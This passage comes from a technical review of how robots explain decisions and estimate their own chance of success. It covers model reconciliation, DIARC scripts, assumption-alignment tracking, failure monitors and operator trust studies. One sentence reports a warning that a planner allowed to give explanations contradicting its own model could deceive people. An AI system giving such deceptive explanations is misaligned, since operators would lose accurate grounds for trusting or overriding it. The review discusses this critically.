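The underwater vehicle may not need the search. If the operator's map matches the vehicle's model from before it inspected point 7, the only correction the operator needs is that waypoints 32 and 36 are not connected, the fact that violated the filter. The software has to search only if the operator's map was already wrong in some other way.

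To know which case applies, the robot needs a model of what the operator believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that it has one, written in the same planning language as the robot's own model, and that the person can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. They acknowledge that a real robot would have to learn the person's model. Contrastive questions avoid this problem because the person chooses what to ask, but the person must notice that something is puzzling and use the same terms as the planner.

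### A faithful account of a false belief

An explanation from the filter or the trace uses the records that led to the decision, whereas one that a language model writes afterwards may not match how the robot decided. A contrastive answer compares the robot's plan with a second one, which the planner makes only after the person asks and may never have considered before. This comparison helps someone judge the decision but doesn't explain how the robot made it.

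None of these methods can show that the obstacle was real. If a reflection from a steel drum had caused a false obstacle reading, the trace would contain the same belief, and the rover would give the same answer. Nor can the methods show that the connection in the underwater vehicle's case was really missing.

Model reconciliation could make such an error worse. The software takes every correction from the robot's model, so a robot whose model was wrong would "correct" an operator whose map was right. Chakraborti and colleagues say the person could then negotiate a change to the robot's model, but their algorithms change only the person's model. They also warn that a planner could deceive people if it were allowed to give explanations that contradict its own model. Requiring explanations to match the model prevents this deception, but the explanations can still be wrong if the model is wrong.

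Luckcuck and colleagues suggest sending an image of the supposed obstacle along with the explanation. The operator could then check the robot's belief as well as its reasoning. *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, a Heriot-Watt University thesis, notes that remote robots often have limited bandwidth. Sending an image would therefore be harder underwater, but a vehicle that can't do so could at least report which sensor detected the blockage, from where and how many times.

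The underwater vehicle could also have looked again before replanning. It had about 186 time units to spare, and a second observation from a different angle might have shown whether the route was really closed.

A robot might also investigate an odd sensor reading by itself. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) reviews methods in which a robot recreates a situation in a simulator and varies it until it finds a possible cause. For the rover, this would work only if the simulator could reproduce reflections from steel drums. Otherwise, the rover might find no cause for the reading except a real obstacle.

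## Robots that estimate their chance of success during a task

When a rover has just changed its route, its operator will probably want to know how likely the rover is to finish. Zhao and colleagues' underwater vehicle calculated its chance of success from a risk model that engineers had built for one type of mission. Two other methods rely more on the results of earlier attempts. One keeps a success rate for each action the robot can perform, and the other compares the robot's current conditions with those it has met before.

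### A robot that can describe its dance

Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Can You Do This?*, demonstrated the first method on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. It ran DIARC, a software architecture that lets a robot take instructions and answer questions in English. DIARC stores every action as a script. This is the one for a dance:

| Part of the script | Content | When the robot uses it |
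|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Arms down, head straight | Before it starts |
| Operating condition | Standing | Throughout the dance |
| Steps | Raise arms, lower arms, look left, look right, look forward, raise arms, lower arms | In this order |
| Postcondition | The robot has danced | After the last step |
| Success probability | 0.9 | When someone asks; updated after each attempt |

Operating conditions are separate from preconditions because some facts have to hold only at the start. To pour from a cup, for example, a robot needs the cup to be full only at the start, but it has to hold the cup the whole time.

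Each step is an action with its own script. Before a step, the software checks the preconditions against the robot's current beliefs and makes sure the action won't lead to a forbidden state. It monitors the operating conditions while the robot moves and checks the postconditions at the end. Some checks require further actions, such as looking at the gripper to see whether it is holding anything. The software records all of this in a tree, with the status of each step and the reason it succeeded or failed, and keeps the tree after the task ends.

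The tree and the scripts let the Nao answer questions at any stage. Before the dance, it listed the seven steps. When the instructor asked, "What is the probability that you can dance?", it answered 0.9. The robot's movements were too quick to discuss during the dance, so the instructor paused it partway through. It then correctly named the current, previous and next steps. After the dance, it gave the probability as 0.91667.

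The researchers had entered the 0.9 themselves, so the first answer didn't come from experience. They don't explain how the robot updated it, but 0.91667 is the result if the 0.9 counts as five earlier attempts with 4.5 successes, and the robot then adds one more success:

(4.5 + 1) / (5 + 1) = 0.91667

Ten earlier attempts and two new successes would give the same figure. Under the first rule, a fall would have reduced the estimate to 4.5 / 6, or 0.75. Five decimal places are misleading for a number that depends on one dance and a guess. It would be more informative to report "about 90%, but based on only one dance".

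### Seven steps at 95%

If the robot has no success rate for a whole action, DIARC multiplies the rates of its steps. A dance in which each step succeeds 95% of the time has this chance of success:

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

A robot that rarely fails at any one step would still fail to complete three dances in ten. To complete 90% of dances, it would need to succeed at each step about 98.5% of the time.

The estimate should rise as the robot completes steps. If each step has a 0.95 chance of success, the chance of finishing after three of seven steps is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. Frasca and colleagues note that the 2020 version of DIARC still gives the probability for the complete action when someone asks halfway through, although the tree contains the information needed to leave out the finished steps.

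For a basic action that the robot has never tried, DIARC assumes a probability of 0.5. If all seven steps are new, the result is:

0.5⁷ ≈ 0.008

If a robot has never tried any of the seven steps in a dance, and it gives each step a default 0.5 chance of success and multiplies them, it will report a chance of less than 1%. The default may be a reasonable way to express ignorance about one step, but the product implies that the robot will almost certainly fail. The estimate also depends on how finely a programmer divided the action. If the same dance had three untried steps, the robot would report 12.5%. It would be better for the robot to say that it has no experience of these steps, or to give a range.

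Multiplication also treats the steps as independent, which they aren't here. The dance raises and lowers the arms twice, and a robot that can raise its arms once can probably do it again. Suppose each of the five different movements either always works or never works, with even odds. The chance of completing the dance is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%, four times the earlier figure. If all five depended on one untested part and so worked or failed together, the chance would be 50%. Even odds for each step can therefore give any answer between 0.8% and 50%, depending on how the steps are related.

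### Simulating the whole task

A failed step can also make a task fail much later. Frasca and Scheutz (2022), in *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance*, give the example of a robot that picks up a parts caddy, drives to a desk and puts the caddy down. If the caddy slips from the gripper, the task fails only at the desk, because the robot can drive without holding anything. Frasca and Scheutz argue that multiplying probabilities misses such delayed effects, so their robot simulates the task several times and records where each attempt ends.

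However, their published pseudocode ends an attempt as soon as any step fails. It would stop when the caddy slipped and never reach the desk. It would also count an attempt as failed if a step missed an effect that no later step needed, which is another case they wanted simulation to handle. For a simple sequence of steps, this program estimates the same probability as multiplying the steps' chances of success, with some random error. The program on the robot may have worked differently.

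Frasca and Scheutz tested the method on a one-armed mobile robot, which had to collect machine parts from tables around a small arena and assemble them in a caddy. The robot first practised fetching each part 25 times and the full assembly 25 times. It then simulated each test task 15 times and carried it out 15 times. For fetching a large gear, the simulations correctly predicted that the robot was most likely to fail when picking up the gear, and Frasca and Scheutz report that the predicted success rate was accurate. Fifteen attempts are too few to test that rate precisely, because a robot with a true success rate of 80% could easily succeed 9 to 15 times.

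The full assembly was harder to predict than the single gear. On the real robot, the motion planner unexpectedly failed to find a way for the arm to grasp the finished caddy, and the predicted completion times were much further from the real ones. More practice would help, but rare failures take a long time to appear. A failure that happens in one of nine attempts on average has about a 5% chance of not occurring in 25 attempts.

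Each success rate in this method depends only on an action's preconditions, so a robot that has learned to fetch large gears can still give an estimate when all the small gears are missing. But the preconditions may omit something that affects success. Frasca and colleagues had already acknowledged that the 2020 version ignored context, such as whether an object is in a cluttered space, where it is harder to pick up than in an open one.

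### Checking the assumptions behind the controller

Assumption-alignment tracking estimates success from the conditions the robot is working in. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that every decision-making program relies on assumptions. In the paper's first example, a simulated robot has to reach its charger before a deadline. The robot's mapping program assumes, among other things, that the camera image has little noise. The path planner assumes that nothing else in the world moves, and the controller assumes that the robot drives straight when told to.

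Programmers write a small checker for each assumption, and the robot runs the checkers throughout the task. Because some assumptions are hard to test and others are easy to overlook, the programmers also add a few progress checkers, which measure results such as average speed and distance covered. The assumption checkers' readings can be noisy, so the software smooths them over time, with 30% of each new value coming from the previous one.

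To turn these readings into a prediction, the robot needs records of earlier attempts, including some in which the assumptions were false. The estimate has four steps:

1. The planner calculates how much longer the task would take if every assumption held.
2. The software finds the moments in past attempts when the readings were most similar to the present ones.
3. For each of these moments, it looks up how much longer the rest of the task took than the planner had expected. This ratio is the slowdown factor, η.
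4. It applies each factor to the current task and gives more weight to the closer matches.

If t is the time already used and R is the planner's estimate of the time remaining, each match predicts a total time of:

t + R × η

For example, suppose that the robot has used 50 seconds, the planner expects another 60, and the deadline is 150 seconds. The software finds four matches (the numbers are invented):

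| Match | Weight | Slowdown factor | Predicted total | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.0 | 110 s | Yes |
| B | 0.3 | 1.2 | 122 s | Yes |
| C | 0.2 | 1.5 | 140 s | Yes |
| D | 0.1 | 2.0 | 170 s | No |

The weights of the matches that finish in time add up to 0.9, so the robot reports a 90% chance of success. Success here means meeting a deadline that the designers chose. With a deadline of 130 seconds, match C would also finish too late, and the chance would fall to 70%.

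The weights given to past cases always add up to 1, however poorly those cases match the present situation. If the robot has never been in a situation remotely like the present one, the software still calculates a probability from the nearest cases as if they were relevant.

### Mazes, blocks and a damaged wheel

Cao and colleagues ran the charger task 41 times in each of four mazes while varying the camera noise, image distortion, wheel speed and sideways drift. They used two mazes for training and the other two for testing. Runs with more violated assumptions took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes. This supports the basic idea, although the researchers chose the faults and wrote the checkers meant to detect them.

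The second robot, a real Sawyer arm, had 300 seconds to arrange nine coloured blocks on a table using a ceiling camera. It made 30 training runs and 30 test runs, and the researchers altered camera settings such as hue and brightness in two-thirds of each set. In a third experiment, a simulated robot in a grid maze could sense only its immediate surroundings.

In all three, the estimates separated successful from failed runs well by halfway through the allotted time. The estimates for the arm and the charger robot did so much earlier, since their cameras showed the whole scene from the start. Most of this early separation came from the assumption checkers, because progress checkers need some progress to measure.

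The researchers also changed conditions in the middle of a run. When they added camera noise after 60 seconds, the prediction based on assumptions fell immediately, and the one based on progress stayed high for a long time because the robot had started well. Two other changes exposed weaknesses in the assumption checkers:

- They damaged the charger robot's steering so badly that it drove in circles. The checkers detected the violations, but the robot went on predicting success, because the worst drift in its training data was less than half as severe.
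- A person kept moving whichever block the arm reached for. The checker that should have noticed a changing scene malfunctioned, and the assumption checkers continued to predict success. The progress checkers correctly indicated likely failure within 30 to 40 seconds.

The damaged wheel is the more worrying case because the estimate was wrong even though the checkers worked. The software had no record of how such a large drift affects a robot, so it used records of milder drifts. An operator would have seen a high chance of success while the robot drove in circles.

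Writing the checkers also takes a lot of work. The charger robot needed about 1,100 lines of code to drive and more than 2,700 to assess itself. Israelsen and Ahmed (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, object that a sophisticated robot may rely on a "staggeringly large" number of assumptions, and that capturing and validating them all is generally difficult. They propose instead that the robot analyse the model it uses to make decisions.

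Cao and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to list every assumption, but their results suggest that a robot can manage with an incomplete list. They tested different subsets of checkers on the charger robot, and the sensor checkers alone gave good predictions early in the task. One reason is that violations tend to occur together. For example, a noisy camera can make the wheels appear to be malfunctioning. This overlap helps with prediction, but it would complicate a diagnosis like the one the Husky attempted for its hot motor.

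*Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2024) proposes deriving explanations from the robot's self-assessment. An operator who learns that the camera image is too noisy can do something about it, which is harder if the robot reports only a falling chance of success.

### Calibrated but useless, discriminating but wrong

A good estimate needs two properties. It is calibrated if tasks given an 80% chance succeed about 80% of the time. It has discriminability if tasks that will succeed get higher estimates than tasks that will fail. Suppose that two robots each attempt 100 tasks and succeed at 70 of them (again with invented numbers):

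| | Estimate for the 70 successes | Estimate for the 30 failures | Calibration error | Discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 70% | 70% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Robot B | 90% | 80% | 31% | 1.0 |

Robot A is perfectly calibrated, but its estimate is useless for deciding which tasks to give it. Robot B's estimates perfectly separate the tasks it would complete from those it would fail. An operator who knew to cancel every task below 85% would avoid all the failures, but one who took the estimates literally would probably start all 30 tasks that would fail, since 80% sounds promising.

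The calibration error in the table is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, an evaluator sorts the estimates into bins, such as 80% to 90%, and compares the average estimate in each bin with the actual success rate. The error is the average difference, weighted by the number of estimates in each bin. For Robot B it is:

0.7 × |0.9 − 1| + 0.3 × |0.8 − 0| = 0.31

Discriminability is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect estimate scores 1.

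Engineers can correct poor calibration afterwards by comparing a robot's estimates with real outcomes. Platt calibration fits a smooth S-shaped curve that converts old estimates into new ones, while isotonic regression uses a step-shaped curve that never goes down. Either method could correct Robot B by moving 90% towards 100% and 80% towards 0%, but it couldn't help Robot A, because all 100 tasks have an estimate of 70% and would all get the same new estimate.

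### A second model that assesses the first

The Sawyer arm's estimates turned out to have poor calibration. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, therefore added a second model, which estimates whether the first model's prediction is correct. It uses four features:

- **Distance:** how far the present readings are from the nearest ones in the training data.
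- **Confidence:** the probability that the first model gives to the outcome it predicts. If it puts the chance of success at 20%, it predicts failure with 80% confidence.
- **Time used:** the share of the predicted total time that has already passed. The paper's abstract describes this differently, as a comparison with the required performance.
- **Completion:** the share of the task that the robot has finished, such as the proportion of block moves.

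The distance restores information that the first model discards when it makes its weights add up to 1. With the damaged wheel, the distance should be large, which would give the second model evidence that the prediction of success may be wrong. But the paper doesn't report a test of that case.

The second model is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that are each trained on a different random sample of the data and then combined. It did better than two other learning methods. The results below come from Cao (2023), a manuscript version of the same paper:

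| Model | Discriminability: charger robot | Discriminability: Sawyer arm | Calibration error: charger robot | Calibration error: Sawyer arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.916 | 0.774 | 9.2% | 24.4% |
| First model with extra data | 0.985 | 0.886 | 3.9% | 17.1% |
| Platt calibration | 0.911 | 0.774 | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.918 | 0.774 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Second model | 0.939 | 0.948 | 0.7% | 2.6% |

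As expected, Platt calibration and isotonic regression greatly reduced the calibration error and had almost no effect on discriminability. The second model appears to improve both, especially for the arm. It had been trained on data that the first model had not seen, so the second row shows the first model with that data added. With the added data, the first model discriminated better than the second for the charger robot but remained badly calibrated for the arm.

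The last row isn't directly comparable with the others. The other scores measure how well a model separates successful tasks from failed ones, while the second model's score measures how well it separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. A model could be good at one and poor at the other.

Another of the paper's experiments, which trained the forest on one feature at a time, allows a fairer comparison. With only the first model's confidence, the forest scored 0.567 for the charger robot and 0.574 for the arm, barely better than chance. With all four features, it scored 0.939 and 0.948. The first model's confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether that model was right, and the other features helped a great deal. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because a forest can overfit a single feature.

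The second model's answer could also be converted into a chance of success. If the first model predicts success and the second gives that prediction a 30% chance of being correct, the chance of success is 30%. If the first model predicts failure and the second gives that prediction a 90% chance of being correct, the chance of success is 10%, because success is the only other outcome. Researchers could then score all the models on the same question. Cao and colleagues leave the best way of combining the two models to future work.

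The amount of data is also smaller than it looks. The 13,844 samples from the arm seem to come from the 60 runs described earlier, or about 230 per run, and all samples from one run share the same outcome. If samples from one run were in both the training and test data, the forest could classify them by identifying the run instead of evaluating the prediction. The researchers don't say whether they kept whole runs together, though the uneven sizes of the data sets suggest they did.

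### Failures of learned skills

Many newer robots move according to a policy rather than a script. The policy is a neural network that has learned from demonstrations how to respond to sensor data. It has no written preconditions to check, so a monitor has to detect other signs of trouble.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes FIPER, which uses two signs of possible failure, one based on the robot's observations and the other on the uncertainty of its intended actions. FIPER raises an alarm when both exceed their thresholds over a short period. It sets these thresholds from a few successful runs using conformal prediction, a statistical method for controlling the rate of errors. It therefore needs no examples of failure, which are often dangerous or expensive to collect. Requiring both signs should reduce false alarms, but a policy that confidently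 makes the wrong movement in a familiar scene might trigger neither.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that checks for two kinds of failure. One part looks for erratic behaviour by measuring how much the policy's planned actions change over time. The other uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, to judge whether the robot is making progress, so it can detect a robot that keeps pushing a closed drawer without behaving erratically. Sentinel is designed to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them, so a robot might drop a glass before the alarm. The paper also notes that these two categories may not include every kind of failure.

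Because running a vision-language model continuously is slow, *RAFAIL* (2026) uses one only beforehand, to annotate successful demonstrations with task progress and the importance of each relationship between objects. While the robot works, a separate detector focuses on the relationships that matter at that stage, such as the one between a gripper and a cup. On three real manipulation tasks, the detector had a balanced accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 65.2% for the best alternative tested.

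Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm. If both were 73.4% and the robot failed at 100 of 1,000 attempts, the detector would catch about 73 failures and raise about 239 false alarms, so about a quarter of its alarms would be real. This may be acceptable if an alarm makes the robot pause and look again, but operators would soon tire of it if every alarm called them.

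These detectors also depend on earlier successes at the task. FIPER needs successful runs to set its thresholds, and RAFAIL needs successful demonstrations to learn which relationships matter. Their accuracy on familiar tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well they would work on a task that nobody has yet shown the robot. Cao and colleagues tested their first model in two mazes that were not in its training data, but the goal and the kinds of fault were the same. Scripts have an advantage here because a robot can use them to estimate its chances at a new combination of familiar steps. Frasca and Scheutz designed their method partly for this purpose, although the robot had practised both tasks they tested.

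## Whether a robot's self-assessment helps its operator

Cao and colleagues judged their estimates by how well the estimates separated successful runs from failed ones. An operator who receives such an estimate must decide whether to take control or let the robot continue. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) studied this decision in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, in which people shared control of a simulated robot that stated its confidence before it set off.

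The confidence came from a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), which splits a robot's competence into five factors. Israelsen and Ahmed illustrate the factors with a doughnut delivery truck avoiding a motorcycle gang that wants to steal its doughnuts.

| Factor | Question | What would lower it for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the user's intent | Does the robot's goal match what the user wants? | The software may have misread the supervisor's instructions |
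| Model and data validity | Does the robot's model match the world? | The model divides the roads and time too coarsely |
| Solver quality | Has the planner found a good enough plan? | The planner could try only a few possibilities |
| Outcome assessment | Are the likely results good enough? | The supervisor adds a detour or a tighter deadline |
| Past experience | How did similar tasks go? | The truck did badly on these roads before |

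Israelsen and Ahmed work out detailed calculations for only two of the factors, solver quality and outcome assessment. The robot in the experiment used only outcome assessment.

### From simulated runs to "good confidence"

For outcome assessment, the robot simulates its plan many times and gives each run a score, z. It then compares the scores with z*, the lowest score that the operator would accept. If p(z) is the share of runs with score z, the two quantities it needs are:

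UPM = Σ (z − z*) × p(z), for the runs above z*

LPM = Σ (z* − z) × p(z), for the runs below z*

The letters stand for upper and lower partial moment. The confidence score is:

2 / (1 + e^(−k log(UPM/LPM))) − 1 = (UPMᵏ − LPMᵏ) / (UPMᵏ + LPMᵏ)

It runs from −1 to 1, and k sets how sharply it changes around 0. With k = 1, it equals the difference between the two quantities divided by their sum.

In the experiment, a robot lost 1 point per move, gained 100 for reaching the goal and lost 100 for driving into a crater. The required score was 0. The real robot simulated each task 100 times, but five invented runs are enough to show the method:

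| Run | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal after 30 moves | 70 |
| 2 | Goal after 35 moves | 65 |
| 3 | Goal after 40 moves | 60 |
| 4 | Goal after 45 moves | 55 |
| 5 | Crater after 20 moves | −120 |

UPM = (70 + 65 + 60 + 55) / 5 = 50

LPM = 120 / 5 = 24

(50 − 24) / (50 + 24) ≈ 0.35

The software translates 0.35 into "good", and the operator reads, "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." If the operator had required at least 50 points, UPM would be 10 and LPM would be 34. The same simulated runs would then give a score of −0.55, and the reported confidence would be "bad".

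The five runs average 26 points. A robot that never entered a crater and always reached the goal after 74 moves would have the same average, but its confidence score would be 1. Israelsen and Ahmed don't use the planner's own average because it doesn't show the risk of a bad result.

The next table lists the experiment's labels. The last column shows the chance of reaching the goal that each label would imply if successes averaged 62.5 points and failures −120, as in the example.

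| Confidence score | Label | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.75 | Very good | Above 93% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | Good | 76% to 93% |
| −0.25 to 0.25 | Fair | 54% to 76% |
| −0.75 to −0.25 | Bad | 22% to 54% |
| Below −0.75 | Very bad | Below 22% |

Conlon and colleagues defined "fair" as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations. In this example, a robot with an equal chance would score −0.32 and report "bad", because a failure loses more points than a success gains. The score depends on the size of gains and losses as well as their frequency, so an operator who reads it as a probability will be misled. Israelsen and Ahmed also consider a version that uses only the odds of success. They find it too coarse in general because it ignores how far a run exceeds or misses the requirement, but an operator might find "four runs out of five" easier to use.

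Israelsen and Ahmed interpret the top score of 1 as certainty that the robot will greatly exceed the requirement, but the formula gives 1 whenever every simulated run exceeds it, even by a single point. A hundred simulated runs without a failure also leave some doubt, because a robot that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of achieving that.

The formula printed in the 2022 study differs from this one and can't produce a score below 0, so a robot using it could never have reported "bad" or "very bad". The robots reported both, which means the software presumably used something closer to Israelsen and Ahmed's formula.

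### Sharing control with the robot

Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people, aged 23 to 77, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant had to get a robot across a grid about 30 squares long. They could drive it themselves, let it drive, switch between the two at any time or abandon the task. Their map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and the areas it had already explored. A crater ended the task, and debris could throw the robot off course while it was driving itself.

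The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a type of report and a type of driving:

- **Reports:** the label came either from the robot's simulations or from a random choice among the five labels.
- **Driving:** the robot either followed its planned policy throughout or chose half its moves that way and the rest at random.

Participants didn't know which types they had. Everyone also completed a set of tasks in which the robot gave no report. After each set, they rated the robot's reliability and capability on a trust questionnaire.

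| Comparison | Task failures | Trust in reliability | Trust in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good driving against partly random driving | Fewer (V = 0.35) | Higher (d = 1.0) | Higher (d = 1.13) |
| Simulation-based report against no report | Fewer (V = 0.22) | No significant difference (p = 0.25) | No significant difference (p = 0.06) |

V measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1, and d measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Driving skill had a moderate effect on failures and a large effect on trust. The report reduced failures, but probably by less than the table suggests. The published V is 0.22, but the test statistic was 19.8 for 904 tasks, which gives V = √(19.8 / 904), or about 0.15.

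Participants also abandoned more tasks when the robot gave a report, so fewer failures don't necessarily mean that more robots reached the goal. Perhaps the report warned them that a task was difficult. The bonus scheme may also have encouraged them to give up. They began each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for abandoning the task or 0.1 for each move they made themselves. Participants who drove 30 squares by hand therefore lost the same 3 points as those who gave up immediately, and took longer.

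Comparing reports with silence does not show whether the content of the reports mattered, because any message about confidence might make people more careful. The random reports could have tested this, but Conlon and colleagues left them out of the analysis of failures. The simulation-based reports also may not always have been accurate. As described, the robot simulated its planned policy without the random moves that some of the robots then made, so those robots would have been overconfident.

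The clearest result concerns who was driving. The researchers measured it with the control proportion:

(robot's moves − participant's moves) / (robot's moves + participant's moves)

If the robot makes 24 moves and the participant makes 6, the proportion is (24 − 6) / 30, or 0.6. It is 1 if the robot does all the driving and −1 if the participant does. Conlon and colleagues found that people let the robot drive significantly less when it reported "bad" or "very bad" than when it reported "good" or "very good". But people tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate. A robot that chose its report at random could therefore lead someone to take over an easy task or hand over a dangerous one.

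People thus changed what they did without reporting much more trust in the robot. Conlon and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire is the reason, because participants may have rated the robot's driving and ignored its ability to assess itself. Too little data is unlikely to explain the lack of a clear effect. The 155 participants answered after two sets of tasks, which would give only 310 questionnaires. But the two tests of whether driving skill affected trust have about 1,090 and 1,150 degrees of freedom, and the tests of whether the reports affected it have about 600. The analysis seems to count each questionnaire several times, which makes differences look more certain than they are, and the reports still had no significant effect.

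Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’*, describe another online navigation study, in which the robot reported its proficiency relative to the operator's expectations. They report better task performance, better-informed choices about who should drive, and increased trust. The two studies' agreement on performance and control is encouraging, but they share the same researchers and the same kind of task. The two papers differ on trust, so the change in behaviour is better supported than the change in trust.

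### Why more trust is not the aim

A good self-assessment report should lead an operator to rely on the robot more for tasks it can do and less for tasks it can't. An operator who trusts the robot too much may send it somewhere it can't cope, while one who trusts it too little does work the robot could have done. A report that raised trust on every task would reduce the second problem but make the first one worse.

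Average trust might then hardly change, which could also explain the questionnaire results. Each questionnaire covered four tasks. If the robot correctly reported "very good" for two and "very bad" for the other two, a participant could learn when to rely on it and still give it a middling rating.

The right amount of reliance also depends on what the alternative costs. Suppose a participant in the experiment had to choose one driver for a whole 30-move crossing, and would always reach the goal when driving by hand. Driving by hand would cost 3 points. If the robot's chance of success is p, letting it drive would cost on average:

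5 × (1 − p)

The two are equal when p is 40%, so a participant should have let a robot with a 50% chance of success drive, even though that robot would have reported "bad" in the earlier example. Conlon and colleagues found that people sometimes used automatic control even after poor reports. They suggested looking for a bias towards automation, but some of those people may have been making a sensible bet.

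The same bet would be foolish with an expensive robot. If the penalty for losing the robot were 100 points instead of 5, the operator should take over unless the robot's chance of success was above 97%. A label such as "good" doesn't reflect this calculation unless the designers account for the penalty when they set the required score or the boundaries between labels. In the experiment, the researchers fixed the required score at 0 for everyone, but in real use the operator would choose it.

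### Reassessing when something unexpected happens

A report given at departure can soon go out of date, for example if debris falls across the route. Repeating the full simulation all the time would take too much computing. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, therefore use a quick check to decide when to repeat it:

1. Before departure, the robot simulates its plan, reports its confidence and stores its predicted position for each moment.
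2. Once a second, it compares its measured position with the prediction.
3. If the difference is too surprising, it simulates the rest of the plan again, including any obstacles it has detected, and reports the new result.

The check uses a surprise index, which is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. It is close to 1 for an expected position and close to 0 for a very unlikely one. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will travel 10 m, with a standard deviation of 1 m. If the robot has travelled 9 m, the index is 0.32. If it has travelled 8 m, the index is 0.046, which would trigger a new assessment if the threshold were 0.05. The robot calculates an index for each of its three coordinates and uses the lowest.

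This implements the model-quality factor in FaMSeC. It responds when a robot does better than expected as well as when it does worse, so the robot can also request more autonomy. But it can only detect events that affect the quantities it monitors. For example, a failing battery would not trigger a check of position until the robot slowed down.

The threshold is a compromise between avoiding false triggers and detecting problems early. Even if every prediction were exactly right, each coordinate would fall below 0.05 by chance in one check out of 20. In some of the simulations, the researchers kept the predicted spread at 1 m or more, which would avoid many of these false triggers but would also let a blocked robot fall almost 2 m behind schedule before a threshold of 0.05 caused a reassessment.

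The researchers tested the check in a simulator and on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, with 20 runs per condition. The surprise index was significantly lower when the robot met rough ground or a blocked path missing from its model than when its model included the rough ground. In the laboratory, sandbags served as the rough ground and a cardboard box blocked the path.

In a further 140 simulated runs, the researchers compared seven thresholds. More sensitive thresholds gave more accurate confidence scores (sensitivity had a correlation of −0.75 with error) but took more computing time (a correlation of 0.86). A single check took 0.003 seconds, while a new assessment took 46 seconds on average. The robot was meant to drive for no more than 60 seconds, not counting time spent on assessments. A robot on solid ground can wait 46 seconds for an assessment, but an underwater vehicle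 may drift in a current while it waits.

"Accurate" in this comparison means close to the score from running the same simulation at every step. The result shows that the trigger reacts in time, but not that a robot reporting high confidence usually succeeds, because any error in the simulator affects both scores. Each assessment used only ten simulated runs, and a robot that fails one time in five has an 11% chance of completing all ten and reporting complete confidence.

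Finally, the researchers ran ten demonstrations with a human supervisor. When a box appeared in front of the Jackal, the robot stopped, reassessed its plan and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove it around the box and gave back control. The Jackal then reported "very good confidence" and finished the route by itself.

The supervisor was Conlon, who had helped design the system and knew what the report meant. He also had a video feed from the robot, which had stopped in front of a box, so he would probably have known what to do without the report. The sandbags would have made a harder test, because an operator watching video might not realise that a robot still moving will arrive too late. Conlon and colleagues present the demonstration as a proof of concept and call for full studies with operators in more complex settings.

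The labels also changed meaning between the papers. The 2024 scale runs from 0 to 1, but the formula as printed can't give a score below 0.5, and "very bad" requires one below 0.25. Adding the logarithm from Israelsen and Ahmed's formula fixes this. With that correction, a robot reports "very good" once its gains are about three times its losses, compared with seven times in 2022. In the earlier example, the chance of success needed for "very good" would fall from 93% to about 85%. An operator who switched systems would see the same label and have no reason to suspect the difference.

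### What the experiments measured

*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, by Norton, Admoni and colleagues, divides this kind of exchange into four stages: the robot assesses itself, it communicates the result, the person understands the message, and the robot reads the person's response. The paper lists measures for each stage. The experiment with 155 people covers some of these stages more fully than others.

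| Stage | What the experiment included | What it would be useful to know |
|---|---|---|
| The robot assesses itself | Labels based on 100 simulations | How often robots with each label succeed without help |
| The robot communicates | One sentence with one of five labels | Whether a percentage or a reason would work better |
| The person understands | Decisions about who should drive | What chance of success people think "good" means |
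| The robot reads the response | A trust questionnaire for the researchers | Whether the robot can notice and correct a misunderstanding |

The researchers quizzed participants on the instructions before they began. Participants' choices during the tasks also show that they understood roughly which labels were good and which were bad, but not that they knew how good each label was. Norton and colleagues divide understanding into perceiving the message, comprehending it and projecting what will happen next. A researcher could test projection by asking, "If this robot attempted the task ten times, how often would it reach the goal?"

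Norton and colleagues list trust, workload and human interventions among the things to measure at the fourth stage. In their scheme, the robot can use these measurements, for example by repeating its message in another form when the person seems not to have understood. The robot in the experiment couldn't do this. If someone took control straight after a "very good" report, it would not ask whether they had seen a danger or misread the label.

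Norton and colleagues also distinguish an estimate of proficiency from an explanation of its causes. The reports in the experiment gave an estimate for the whole route and no explanation. A participant who read "bad" didn't know where the debris was, so had to guess when to take over. A message such as "debris ahead between squares 12 and 15" might have let them drive those four squares and leave the rest to the robot.

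The robot could have supplied that message, because its model of the grid contained every obstacle, crater and patch of debris. Apart from the deliberately random driving, only the debris introduced chance, and the model included that too. These are close to the best conditions for self-assessment. By contrast, the experience of Cao and colleagues' robot with the damaged steering didn't match its situation, and it went on predicting success while driving in circles. Operators who follow inaccurate reports as readily as accurate ones would probably have left it in control.

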